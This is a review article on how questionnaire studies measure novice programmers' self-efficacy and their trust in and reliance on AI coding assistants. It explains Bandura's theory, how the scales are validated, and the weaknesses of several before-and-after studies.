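# Self-efficacy and trust in AI assistants among novice programmers: what questionnaire studies have found

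## Confidence, trust and reliance: what the studies measure

Programming self-efficacy is a person's confidence in their ability to write, read and debug code. Researchers in computing education measured it with questionnaires long before chatbots could write programs. Now that beginners do their exercises with AI assistants (chatbots, code-completion tools and coding agents built on large language models), researchers also ask whether using an assistant changes students' confidence, and whether that confidence, or their trust in the assistant, corresponds to their actual skill. Most of this research concerns novice programmers, meaning students in or just past a first programming course.

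Tran, Harper and Price (2026), in *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, interviewed 13 engineering students near the end of an introductory MATLAB programming course. One was a first-year electrical engineering student who had never programmed before and used AI to generate code. She replied "Like, with AI or without AI?" when the interviewer asked how confident she was that effort on her assignments would pay off.

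Students answering a questionnaire can't ask what an item means. A student who has just solved an exercise with a chatbot might rate the statement "I can write a program that solves a new problem" 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. If she means that she could do it alone, the 6 is about programming self-efficacy. If she is picturing herself with the chatbot open, it is closer to AI self-efficacy, her confidence in her ability to get useful work or learning out of an assistant. She may also be mostly relieved that the code ran. Even if she means that she could do it alone, she could be mistaken. One student had this doubt about herself and asked in an interview, "Do I know this, or is it just AI doing it for me?"

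### Self-efficacy and its sources

The concept comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who wanted to explain why some treatments for phobias work better than others. Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, defined an efficacy expectation as the conviction that one "can successfully execute the behavior required to produce the outcomes". He kept it apart from an outcome expectation, a person's estimate that a given behaviour will lead to a given result. A student can be certain that writing loops every evening would get her through the exam and still doubt that she can write a loop. (The interview question about effort paying off is, strictly, nearer to an outcome expectation.)

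Efficacy expectations differ in how difficult a task they cover, how widely they generalise, and how well they survive bad experiences. Bandura complained that most studies ignored these differences and asked patients one global question at one point in the treatment. He thought the answers mixed hope and wishful thinking with faith in the therapist. The same complaint applies fairly directly to our student's 6, with the chatbot in place of the therapist.

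Bandura named four sources of self-efficacy. The most powerful is performance accomplishments, which later writers call mastery experience. A student whose program runs expects to manage the next one, while repeated failure lowers her expectations, particularly early on. The second source is watching others, which has a weaker effect. Phobic patients gained more from seeing someone struggle and succeed than from seeing an expert succeed with ease. If students learn from watching a chatbot in this way at all, one that prints a finished program in three seconds is more like the expert. The third source is verbal persuasion, which is easy to provide, but experience that contradicts it soon wipes out the gain. The fourth is bodily and emotional state. A student who tenses up at an error message may take the tension as evidence that she cannot code.

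### Why an assistant could raise confidence or lower it

Margulieux, Prather and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Regulation, Self-Efficacy, and Fear of Failure Interactions with How Novices Use LLMs*, give reasons to expect a rise in self-efficacy. An assistant's quick, positive feedback helps students find and correct their errors. Its starter code and debugging help let them complete more tasks, and completing tasks early in learning builds self-efficacy even when students have ample support. Persuasion may also raise self-efficacy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system displayed, and stayed high after the AI was gone.

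Bandura's theory also gives a reason to expect little or no rise. A success strengthens self-efficacy more when people attribute it to skill than when they attribute it to luck or "special external aids", and they are more likely to credit the aids when the aids are more extensive. Success with little effort suggests ability, but success at an easy task gives people no new information about their ability. An assistant makes a hard exercise feel easy, so what a student concludes about her ability depends on whether she credits herself or the assistant. If she credits the assistant, the theory predicts a smaller gain rather than a loss. Her confidence would fall only if something else happened, for example if she decided that she could not have done the exercise alone, or if she tried the next one without help, failed, and blamed her own ability.

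All this assumes that people notice how much help they had. *Harder Than You Think*, a set of eight experiments with 2,440 online participants, gives reason to doubt this. People judged their own performance more accurately when help came after a delay or when they had to actively choose it. A code-completion tool that fills in the next line unasked gives help immediately and without that choice. Search engines seem to cause a similar confusion. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites earlier work in which people mistook knowledge they had looked up for their own.

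Bandura questioned the idea that people have to work unaided to become convinced of their competence. He recommended starting with strong help, then removing the aids "to verify personal efficacy", and finally having the person practise independently in varied conditions. By that standard, confidence that a student builds with an AI assistant remains unverified until the student has worked without the assistant.

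### How answers become numbers

A Likert item is a statement that a person rates on a fixed scale, for instance from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Any single item is a noisy measure, since a student may misunderstand a word or be in a bad mood, so researchers ask several items about the same thing and add or average the answers into a scale score. *CS1* (Lakanen and Isomöttönen, 2023), a Finnish study of a first university programming course (usually called CS1), measured general self-efficacy with eight 7-point items, which give a total between 8 and 56 or an average between 1 and 7. The points have no natural unit. A 5 does not correspond to any particular amount of programming skill, and two students who both answer 5 may differ a good deal.

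A correlation, written *r*, describes how closely two measurements go together across a group of people. It ranges from −1 (one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (both rise together in a perfect straight line). Squaring *r* gives the share of the differences in one measurement that goes along with differences in the other, so an *r* of .50 corresponds to 25%. A correlation alone does not show whether one thing caused the other or a third thing caused both.

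Questionnaires differ in length and range, so a rise of half a point on one cannot be set directly beside a rise of three points on another. A standardised effect size gets round this by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

*d* = (average after − average before) / standard deviation

If a class's mean score rises from 4.5 to 5.0 and the standard deviation is 1.0, *d* is the change divided by the standard deviation, or 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the individual changes instead, which can give a very different figure from the same data. Studies also report a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no difference or relation. Researchers usually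 call a result statistically significant when *p* is below .05. Because *p* depends partly on sample size, a real change can easily fail to reach significance in a class of twenty, and a trivial one can be significant in a survey of thousands.

### What confidence predicted before AI assistants

Teachers became interested in self-efficacy because it correlated with grades and with staying in the subject. Lakanen and Isomöttönen cite a meta-analysis by Honicke and Broadbent, which pooled 53 studies from all disciplines and found a correlation of .33 between academic self-efficacy and academic performance, or about 11% of variance shared. In computing, *Understanding the Effects of Using Parsons Problems to Scaffold Code Writing* (2023) reviews work by Wiedenbeck, who linked self-efficacy to debugging performance and course grades, and by Miura, who found that students with higher self-efficacy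 were more likely to enrol in a college computer science course. Hunt and colleagues (2022) call the research on persistence limited, but what exists suggests that women rate their computing ability lower and that this reduces their stated intention to continue.

It is harder to tell whether self-efficacy improves performance or performance raises self-efficacy. In *The effect of self-efficacy and pair programming experience in learning results*, Mei, Ping and Shen (2024) gave 36 students a questionnaire and then a Java quiz. The more confident students tended to score higher, and the researchers conclude that self-efficacy has a positive impact on performance. But students who know more Java have good reason to be more confident about it, and data from a single sitting cannot separate the two explanations. Experiments provide better evidence. Margulieux and colleagues cite interventions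 in introductory courses that raised both students' self-efficacy and their performance. The influence probably runs both ways. Lakanen and Isomöttönen cite earlier work in which self-efficacy rose as students progressed through an introductory course without an AI assistant, so a rise over a semester is not in itself evidence that an assistant had an effect.

Confidence did not closely match skill in those years either. In the Finnish course, students with prior programming experience started out more confident but did not get better grades. Lakanen and Isomöttönen discuss a study by Gorson and O'Rourke, which found that students judged themselves harshly in many ordinary programming situations, perhaps because they did not yet have a clear picture of how professionals work. *Learning to Program* (2016) found that the link between self-efficacy and performance in a first course differed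 between women and men.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is about the assistant, whereas self-efficacy is a student's belief in her own ability. The usual starting point for defining trust is Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines. They treat trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that the automation will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, meaning what the person does with the machine. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow, so trust guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence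 also affects reliance, so a student's programming self-efficacy may affect whether she uses the chatbot's code, independently of how much she trusts it.

Students' trust in an AI assistant may not match how much they rely on it. In a programming course, a student who thinks the chatbot is often wrong might still paste its code to meet a deadline, while another who trusts it completely might write everything by hand because the exam will be on paper. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that, in a study outside programming, people's questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system correlated at .425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which leaves about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that trust scores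 do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Whether a person relies on advice appropriately depends on whether the advice is right or wrong and whether the person accepts or rejects it, which makes four cases.

| | Student accepts the advice | Student rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
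| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Adding the two appropriate cells, right advice accepted and wrong advice rejected, gives an overall score that can mislead. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants who saw only its overall advice accepted 67.8% of the right advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. Weighting those rates by 75% and 25% gives 61.8% appropriate reliance. Other participants, who saw more detailed advice with explanations, scored higher, at 66.9%. But they accepted 77.4% of the right advice and rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice, so they were more compliant and no better at telling good advice from bad. Because the AI was usually right, accepting all of its advice would have scored 75%, more than either group.

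Acceptance of AI advice is hard to measure because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, a person whose final answer agrees with the AI may have held that answer all along. Researchers can check this by recording the person's own answer before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does so, and defines over-reliance as giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. This definition is stricter than the table's and hard to apply to beginners, who often have no answer of their own to give up.

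Writers on education also use "over-reliance" to mean letting the assistant do work that students were meant to learn from, which the table does not cover. If a student accepts twenty correct solutions in a row, each one counts as appropriate reliance, but the student may have learned very little.

### Calibration

Calibration is how well a judgement matches the facts. Lee and See apply the term to trust, which they call overtrust when it exceeds a machine's capabilities and distrust when it falls short of them. Students' confidence in themselves also needs to match what they can do without the assistant. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) uses "calibration" to mean an accurate picture of both one's own abilities and the tool's. Its participants expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds on average, but it saved them 7.5 seconds and made them slower on the simple versions of the tasks.

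A correlation between confidence and skill does not establish calibration. If every student in a class overrated their skill by the same amount, confidence and skill would correlate perfectly (*r* = 1), but the whole class would still be overconfident. A class can also be about right on average while its weakest students think they are the strongest. To check calibration, researchers have to compare confidence ratings with scores on a test taken without the assistant, and trust ratings with how often the assistant was right.

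## The self-efficacy questionnaires and how they were adapted for AI

The best-tested questionnaires on programming self-efficacy date from before ChatGPT, so their instructions don't cover whether students should count help from an AI assistant when rating their confidence. Researchers have since reused these questionnaires with students who may have an assistant open all the time. They have also written new scales to measure confidence in using AI.

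### From general confidence to particular tasks

The broadest instrument is the Motivated Strategies for Learning Questionnaire, which Paul Pintrich and colleagues published in 1991 for college students in any subject. In its self-efficacy part, students rate eight statements about their current course, such as that they expect an excellent grade, from 1 (not at all true of me) to 7 (very true of me). The statements don't mention code, so they are easy to reuse in different courses, and researchers have used them in introductory programming. But the statement about grades is close to what Bandura called an outcome expectation. A student who is allowed to use a chatbot for her assignments can expect a good grade for reasons that have little to do with her programming ability.

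Other scales refer to the subject in general rather than to a specific task. *Understanding the Effects of Using Parsons Problems to Scaffold Code Writing* used six statements from a longer computer science scale by Wiebe and colleagues, including "I am sure that I can learn programming" and "I can get good grades in computer science". Total scores range from 6 to 30.

Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck's 1998 Computer Programming Self-Efficacy Scale mainly measures students' confidence in specific programming tasks. It has 32 items and was for years the standard instrument in introductory courses. The original items were about C++. Askar and Davenport (2009) reworded them for Java in *An Investigation of Factors Related to Self-Efficacy for Java Programming* and printed the whole list. The tasks range from writing a program that displays a greeting to debugging "a long and complex program" of one's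 own. A few items concern work habits, such as concentrating amid distractions. Students answer on a scale from 1 (not at all confident) to 7 (absolutely confident), with 4 labelled "50/50".

Students are told to mark 1 if a term or task is totally unfamiliar. Askar and Davenport gave the scale to first-year students in Ankara at the start of a Java course. Totals can range from 32 to 224, and the 42 women averaged 44 and the 167 men 74, or about 1.4 and 2.3 per item. Some students must have marked 1 because they didn't know what a word meant. Scores that start this low will rise over a semester partly because students learn the vocabulary.

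Danielsiek, Toma and Vahrenhold (2017), in *An Instrument to Assess Self-Efficacy in Introductory Algorithms Courses*, based their 21-item Algorithms Self-Efficacy Scale on the 1998 scale. The new scale is for students who have passed a first programming course, and its items cover designing an algorithm, working out its running time, and writing and tracing pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). Steinhorst, Petersen and Vahrenhold (2020), in *Revisiting Self-Efficacy in Introductory Programming*, replaced the 1998 scale because the content, audience and programming languages of first courses had changed. Their instrument covers most of the languages and programming styles taught in CS1. Margulieux and colleagues used it in a 2023 course with a 7-point agreement scale and a "No Answer" option for students who did not know a term.

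Later courses have their own scales. Ritzhaupt, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) introduced the Software Engineering Self-Efficacy Scale in *Design, development, and preliminary validity and reliability evidence*. They wrote 87 candidate items and tested them with 527 undergraduates, who were not beginners because they had taken or were just finishing a software engineering course. The answers fell into five groups: requirements, teamwork, quality management, design and architecture, and agile methods (ways of building software in short cycles). Ritzhaupt and colleagues wrote new items because general ones predict little when they don't fit the demands of the situation or when it is unclear what they measure. A single overall score would not show, for example, that a student is confident about writing code but unsure how to check it.

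### How researchers validate a scale

When writing their items, Danielsiek and colleagues dropped almost half of the 1998 list, including items on reserved words (the fixed vocabulary of a programming language) and on using other people's functions. They avoided naming particular algorithms such as Quicksort, because a student might then rate whether she had memorised that algorithm. They also left out "problem solving", which they considered too vague for students at this level.

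Next, researchers need to find out how students understand the wording. Danielsiek and colleagues ran a small pilot in which no student reported trouble understanding the items. Altun and Mazman (2012) translated the 1998 scale into Turkish in *Programlamaya İlişkin Öz Yeterlilik Algısı Ölçeğinin Türkçe Formumun Geçerlilik ve Güvenirlik Çalışması*, and reworded some items after meeting with three graduate students. A cognitive interview is more thorough, because the student answers an item and then explains what she took it to mean. A pilot without complaints is weaker evidence, since a student who has misread an item usually does not know it.

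The third step is factor analysis, in which researchers give the items to a few hundred students and use the correlations between answers to find groups of items that go together. They interpret each group as reflecting a single underlying belief, called a factor. An item's loading shows how closely it is tied to its factor. Danielsiek and colleagues had 362 complete responses, 309 from Münster in Germany and 53 from three American colleges. They found four factors that together accounted for 66.3% of the variance in the answers. The item on coming up with an algorithm when there is someone to call for help had a loading of .916 on the design factor. The item on finding a counterexample to a faulty algorithm had a loading of only .390, but they kept it. An exploratory analysis like this should be followed by a confirmatory one, in which researchers fix the groups in advance and test whether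 they fit new data.

Naming the factors is a matter of judgement. Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck called one factor "independence and persistence"; its items were about finishing a project with various kinds of support. Danielsiek and colleagues wrote matching items for two tasks, designing an algorithm and analysing its running time, and found that the items grouped by task. They left open whether the original interpretation needs revising.

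The fourth step is internal consistency, the extent to which students answer the items of a scale alike. The usual figure is Cronbach's alpha. If the items have similar spreads, it depends on just two things, the number of items *k* and their average correlation with one another, *r*:

α = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

A long scale gets a high alpha fairly easily, because alpha rises with the number of items even when the average correlation between them stays the same. If that correlation is .6, alpha is .88 with five items, .93 with nine and .98 with 32. Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck's 32 items reached .98, and the nine that Altun and Mazman kept reached .928. A high alpha shows only that the items correlate with one another, which they would also do if every student misread them in the same way.

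The final checks compare a questionnaire with other measures. Its scores should correlate with related measures (convergent validity), be distinguishable from measures of something else (discriminant validity) and relate to outcomes such as behaviour or grades (criterion validity). Danielsiek and colleagues found a correlation of .77 between their scale and the 1998 programming scale. This is high enough that the two scales may measure the same thing, though the researchers point out that performance in the two kinds of course is also correlated. Conscientiousness, a personality trait linked to academic success, correlated at .32 with self-efficacy at the end of the course.

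They also checked whether scores changed as Bandura's theory predicts. Among the 107 students who answered at both the start and end of the course, the average rose from 4.56 to 5.37. Students in the lowest quarter at the start gained 1.46 points, and those in the highest quarter gained 0.32. The theory predicts larger gains from a low start, but part of that pattern would appear in any noisy measure, because people who score unusually low once tend to score closer to the average the next time. For 28 students, they could also compare self-efficacy after the midterm with self-reported exam grades, and they found no significant correlation. That sample is too small to settle the question, since even Honicke and Broadbent's average correlation of .33 would not have been significant with so few students.

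The newer introductory scale has been through more rounds of testing. Steinhorst and colleagues ran exploratory and confirmatory factor analyses in several populations and found an acceptable fit for their own instrument, while the factor structure of the 1998 scale was less robust. Cetin Uzun (2024), in *Revisiting Self-Efficacy in Computer Science*, repeated the testing in an introductory course and a data structures course, adding measures of general self-efficacy. A follow-up paper by Cetin Uzun, Margulieux and Liao, *Programming Self-Efficacy in CS* (2025), reports robust internal consistency and convergent validity in both courses. However, Steinhorst and colleagues warn researchers to consider the educational context before comparing subscale scores between groups.

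### Does help count?

These steps don't establish what help students assume they can use. The item "I can write a program that sorts a list" meets most of the criteria above, but it doesn't specify whether a student may look things up, ask a friend or paste the task into a chatbot.

Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck did consider support, some 25 years before it became such a large problem. Six of their items ask about finishing a programming project under different conditions: after being shown how to solve the problem, with only the language manual, with someone to call, after getting help to start, with plenty of time, or with only the built-in help facility. These items are useful now, but they are also dated. In 2009 a built-in help facility meant searchable documentation. A student today could reasonably take it to mean the assistant in her code editor, which would turn an item about working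 with very little help into one about working with a great deal.

Conditions such as having someone to call do seem to affect students' answers. On the algorithms scale, students averaged 5.27 on coming up with an algorithm if they could call someone for help, and 4.42 on finding ways past the problem if they got stuck while coming up with one. This gap of 0.85 is slightly larger than the 0.81 rise in the average for the whole scale over a semester, but it is only a rough indication because the two statements differ in more than the help. Students also rated themselves as highly when the condition was having a lot of time as when it was having someone to call.

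An invented example shows how much an assistant could change a student's ratings. A student near the end of CS1 rates four statements, modelled on the 1998 items, from 1 to 7. The middle column shows her ratings when she imagines working alone, and the right-hand column shows them when she imagines having the chatbot open.

| Statement | Working alone | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| I could write a program that averages three numbers | 6 | 7 |
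| I could write a long program from a clear specification | 2 | 6 |
| I could debug a long program of my own | 2 | 5 |
| I could rewrite confusing code so that it is clear | 3 | 6 |
| **Average** | **3.25** | **6.00** |

Her answers in both columns are honest, and her skill and her beliefs about herself are the same in each. Suppose that everyone in a class of 100 answers for working alone in September, but 20 students like her are answering for working with the chatbot by December. The class average rises by 20% of 2.75, or 0.55 points. If the standard deviation in September was 1.0, as it was in the algorithms course, that is a *d* of 0.55, a medium-sized effect, although nobody's confidence in working alone has changed. Conversely, if the course ends with a paper exam, students may switch to answering for working without the chatbot, and the class will appear to have lost confidence.

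The timing of a questionnaire could make the switch more likely. *Jiving with LLMs* describes an exercise in which first-year engineering and computer science students added comments to code in FORTRAN, a language new to them, and then ran it through ChatGPT. They answered items from the 1998 scale before the exercise and again afterward, when they had just used the chatbot.

Cronbach's alpha would not reveal the problem. A student who pictures the chatbot probably does so for every item, so her answers remain consistent with one another. If half a class reads the items one way and half the other, alpha may even rise, because the difference in reading shifts all of a student's answers in the same direction. Cognitive interviews are much better at catching this problem, because a student can ask which reading is meant, as the MATLAB student did.

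There is a little evidence from outside programming that students answer self-efficacy questionnaires with the AI tool in mind. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026) compared 13 people who wrote with different amounts of AI help. Average writing self-efficacy was 82.2 with full AI support and 61.8 without any, but the low figure came mainly from one participant who was used to writing with AI. The paper suggests that full support may build confidence in writing with AI rather than in writing independently. This explanation is sensible, but 13 people are too few to confirm it.

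### Scales for confidence in using AI

One solution is to measure the two kinds of confidence separately. Prather, Margulieux and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Student Self-Efficacy for Programming with Generative AI*, presented in August 2026 at ICER, the main research conference on computing education. According to the paper, researchers had previously studied students' use of generative AI with informal rubrics and questionnaires. The team wrote 11 items about using generative AI to learn programming, in the style of the Steinhorst scale, and cut them to five. They gave these alongside the Steinhorst scale in an introductory course that fully integrates AI.

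The five items showed strong internal reliability, which is harder to achieve with five items than with 32. Answers to them were also distinguishable from answers to the Steinhorst subscales. If students in an AI-integrated course took every statement about programming to mean programming with AI, the two sets of answers would probably be hard to tell apart. The difference suggests that many students keep the two kinds of confidence separate, at least when they see both sets of items. This evidence is indirect, because the answers could also differ just because one set of items repeatedly mentions AI. A student who answers only the Steinhorst items doesn't have the other items to alert her to the distinction.

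Scores on the AI scale were also related to how students used AI. Prather and colleagues count this as criterion validity, and they use cognitive interviews as further evidence that the five items measure what they should. The link with usage is evidence that the scale measures something real about students and their tools, but it does not show that confident students use AI well or learn more from it.

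They also report strong support for the validity of the older Steinhorst scale in the AI-integrated course. Most validation statistics depend on correlations, so they would not change if every student in the new course counted the assistant's help and rated every item one point higher than she would have in 2020. The retest therefore supports using the scale to compare students within such a course. Comparing the course's average with that of a course from before ChatGPT requires the further assumption that a rating of 5 means the same thing in both.

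Other researchers have measured AI self-efficacy with fewer questions. Tran, Marwan and Price (2026), in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, taught first-year engineering students to describe a program in plain English well enough for a language model to write it. They argue that traditional programming scales miss what is difficult about this, so they adapted three items from a more general instrument, the General LLM AI Self-Efficacy Scale. Students rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were in giving effective prompts, in judging whether the output was correct, and in completing programming tasks with such tools. The last item mentions the tools, so it is clear that students should count the AI's help when rating their confidence. The second item partly measures confidence in programming itself, because judging whether code is correct takes some programming knowledge.

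Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, measured programming self-efficacy and confidence in prompting separately in a first-year course in Toronto. They measured self-efficacy at the start of the semester with items from a validated instrument. For confidence in prompting, they wrote two items of their own, which students rated from 1 to 5 after a lesson in week 8. One asked whether students now knew how to use tools like ChatGPT to support their learning, and the other asked whether they had known this before the lesson. The gain in confidence was the difference between the two ratings. Asking about both after the lesson has an advantage, since students may not realise how little they knew until they have been taught. But students who have just finished a lesson can easily guess that their "before" rating ought to be lower than their "now" rating.

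These measures also rest on different definitions of AI self-efficacy. Prather and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues ask about learning with AI, while Tran, Marwan and Price ask about getting a correct program from it. A student could be excellent at getting correct programs from AI but still learn very little with it. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) found that students who reported more dependent reliance, meaning that they handed over a lot of work with little checking, tended to report higher self-efficacy for writing with AI (*r* = .64). If something similar holds in programming, a student who scores high on an AI self-efficacy scale may hardly program at all.

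### What happens when researchers change a scale

Few researchers have time for 32 items, so they shorten the questionnaire. Altun and Mazman did this carefully. They translated all 32 items, removed the references to a particular language, and collected answers from 152 university students, about a quarter of whom had taken more than five programming courses. The four original factors did not reappear. Instead, 29 items formed one factor, and the three simplest tasks formed a second. With the help of two experts, they picked six of the 29, kept the three simple ones, and confirmed the two-factor structure with 143 other students. The nine-item version is sound by ordinary standards, but it omits all six items that set conditions for finishing a project, so it no longer specifies what help students should imagine having.

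The shorter version also gives simple tasks more weight, since they make up three of its nine items but only three of the original 32. A beginner who rates those three tasks 7 and everything else 2 would average 2.5 on the 32-item scale and 3.7 on the nine-item one.

Dropping items that a course has not covered has a similar effect. Cetin Uzun, Margulieux and Liao recommend it with good reason, because answers about unknown material are mostly noise. In the algorithms study, one student's score rose from 1.5 to 5.85, apparently because the student had followed the instruction and marked 1 for every technical term at the start. But the choice of items can determine how two courses compare. The American students in that study gained 1.27 points and the German students 0.65, but three of the items were about dynamic programming, a technique the German course did not teach. Without those three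 items, the gains were 0.87 and 0.69.

The 1998 scale shares the abbreviation CPSES with two others, so the name is a poor guide to a scale's content. *From Prisons to Programming* (2024), a study of web design courses in prisons and jails, used a Computer Programming Self-Efficacy Scale with 16 items and five subscales, one of which concerns how far students see programming as cooperative work. *Computer Programming Self-Efficacy Scale (CPSES) for Secondary School Students* presents the other, which has 31 items and a single factor and was tested on 233 pupils aged 12 to 14.

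Rewording items for AI is riskier than replacing "C++" with "Java". Adding "without using an AI assistant" to every item would remove the ambiguity, but it would also remind students of the assistant and perhaps make them wonder how they would manage without it. That alone could lower their scores, and averages from earlier years would no longer be a fair comparison. Asking each question twice, once about working with the assistant and once about working without it, would double the length of the questionnaire but would at least measure the gap for each student.

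Changing the response options can also make results harder to interpret. Yong, Estey and Nacenta (2026), in *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support*, gave a modified Algorithms Self-Efficacy Scale to 12 students in a second-year data structures and algorithms course (usually called CS2). The students had five options before each session and seven afterwards, so that someone who had already chosen the highest option could still report a gain. Suppose a student chooses 5 out of 5 before and 6 out of 7 after. Her raw score has risen by one point, but both answers are two steps above the neutral midpoint, and as a share of the available range her score has fallen from 100% to 83%.

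## Before-and-after measurements without an AI-free comparison group

A teacher can easily measure a change in confidence by giving students the same questionnaire before and after they work with an AI assistant. The difference between the two scores measures how much their answers changed, but not how much they would have changed if the same students had spent the time on the same tasks without the assistant.

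### Fifteen students and a GPT-3.5 plug-in

Amoozadeh, Nam and colleagues, in *Student-AI Interaction* (2024), watched 15 CS1 students at the University of Houston write Python programs. The students, 13 of them in their first year, volunteered from a class of 110 in return for five bonus points. Each had an individual session of up to an hour for three tasks on course topics such as strings, lists and functions. A code editor plug-in gave them access to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which the researchers chose partly because their earlier trust survey suggested that students knew it best. Students could use it as much or as little as they liked, but they could not search the web.

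The students finished 40 solutions, 29 of them with the assistant's help. Of the solutions written with help, 19 were correct (66%), compared with 8 of the 11 written without it (73%). This comparison is not a fair test of the assistant, because students could save their questions for the tasks they found hard.

Students asked for the entire solution in 20 of the 60 prompts, usually by copying in the task description at the start. Another 19 prompts were about coding concepts, such as how to append to a list, 11 were about errors, and 10 were about the program's logic. After 18 of the prompts, students copied the whole answer with no sign of having checked it, and few ran their programs to test them. Copying was unreliable because the model was weak. Students P14 and P15 both pasted in the full description of every task, but P14 got all three right and P15 got all three wrong. Current assistants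 would seldom fail exercises at this level, so a student who works like P15 would now probably hand in three correct programs.

The researchers failed to capture the first five students' pre-test answers, so they have before-and-after scores for only ten students. They describe three of those ten.

| Student | How the student worked | Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P6 | Two tasks alone, five prompts partway through the other | All correct | 4.00 | 4.75 |
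| P9 | Pasted in the full description of every task | All correct | 2.58 | 1.75 |
| P13 | Three prompts on the first task | One wrong, two unfinished | 3.92 | 3.00 |

The researchers write that they have too few observations to draw any statistically sound conclusion about the difference between the two sets of scores. Elsewhere in the paper they are less careful, suggesting that using the assistant improved P6's view of her own ability and that pasting in full descriptions is associated with lower self-efficacy.

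P6's gain in confidence is weak evidence for an effect of AI, because she solved two of her three tasks without it, and Bandura's theory predicts that such successes raise self-efficacy. P13 got no tasks right, which is enough to explain his drop in confidence. P9 submitted three correct programs but ended up less confident, perhaps because she had concluded that she couldn't have written them herself. That would fit the theory, but the researchers didn't ask her. P10, P14 and P15 also pasted in every task, and the researchers don't single out any of them for a drop in confidence. Some of the changes they do highlight are likely to be noise, since they picked the most noticeable out of ten.

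### Eight items or twelve?

There is also some doubt about which questions these students answered. Amoozadeh and colleagues cite the 1991 Motivated Strategies for Learning Questionnaire as their source. Its self-efficacy part has eight statements, and an average of eight whole-number answers has to be a multiple of one eighth. Neither P9's 2.58 nor P13's 3.92 is therefore possible, unless the students skipped some statements. The closest possible averages are 2.50 and 2.63 for P9, and 3.88 and 4.00 for P13. With twelve statements, both scores are possible, as 31/12 and 47/12, and so are the other four scores in the table.

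According to the University of Duisburg-Essen Learning Lab, the original questionnaire has 31 motivation items in six subscales, with answers from 1 to 7. The Houston students answered on a five-point scale. The researchers may have reached twelve items by adding the four from a neighbouring subscale, on whether students think their results depend on their own effort. Or they may have written new items, since they describe the statements as being about programming abilities, which the original ones don't mention.

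This matters particularly for P9, whose answers fell by ten steps in total across twelve items. If several of those items were about her expected course grade, she may have been thinking about the exam, whereas a fall on items about writing code would be closer to a loss of programming self-efficacy.

### How three students became a finding

Elnaffar, Rashidi and Abualkishik (2026), in *Teaching with AI*, reviewed 58 studies of AI in programming education. Under the heading "Improve Self-Efficacy", they cite the Houston study for the claim that some students reported increased self-efficacy in solving problems with AI. Yong and colleagues also cite it for a rise, and add that relying completely on AI "correlated with lower self-efficacy". Both citations match sentences in the Houston paper's discussion, but that paper describes a rise for only one student, P6, and gives no correlation coefficient.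 Neither citing sentence mentions that only ten students had usable data, or that the researchers had ruled out a statistical conclusion. A reader who saw the two claims separately could easily take them for two results about two groups of students.

### Two sessions of ChatGPT in an R seminar

In a larger study at the University of Münster, *AI Support in R Coding*, Feistauer and Kennedy (2025) measured psychology students' confidence in using R, a programming language for statistics. The researchers note that many psychology students are surprised by how much statistics and R coding their degree requires. Over 13 sessions in the winter of 2023–24, the students analysed data from four psychological experiments. The lecturers introduced ChatGPT 3.5 only in the last two sessions, once students knew enough R to judge its answers. In the first of these, students fixed errors that the lecturers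 had put into a script. In the second, they wrote their own analysis, and 95% chose to use AI.

Of 91 students, 57 rated their confidence in R both at the end of the third experiment, which they had analysed without ChatGPT, and at the end of the fourth. A typical item was "If I really make an effort, I can master difficult tasks in R, too." Average confidence rose by 0.10 on a five-point scale (*d* = 0.22, *p* = .054), which just missed significance in a one-sided test for an increase. Confidence rose for 32 students, fell for 22 and stayed the same for three.

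Feistauer and Kennedy conclude that two sessions are not enough to change students' confidence substantially. This is reasonable, but the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from −0.05 to 0.48, so the data are also compatible with a rise of almost half a standard deviation. Even a significant rise would have been hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because the students had completed three more sessions of R by then and the last analysis was a different one. A third measurement, after the second experiment, would have shown how fast their confidence was growing before AI was introduced.

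The study did find one clear change, in students' confidence in R *with* AI support. Their average score on the five items measuring it fell by 0.24 (*d* = −0.39, *p* = .004). This was one of 11 exploratory analyses, and running more analyses makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by chance. A standard correction divides the .05 threshold by 11, which gives .0045, and the *p*-value is just below that.

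The researchers attribute the fall to disappointed expectations, since students had heard a great deal about ChatGPT before they found out what it was like to use. The wording of the items supports this explanation but also makes the fall hard to interpret. The first questionnaire used the item "With AI support, I think I can master difficult tasks in R, too." The researchers removed "I think" from the second questionnaire because students now had experience to go on. The first score is therefore a forecast and the second is a report. The second item also makes a slightly stronger claim, and some students may have rated it lower for that reason alone.

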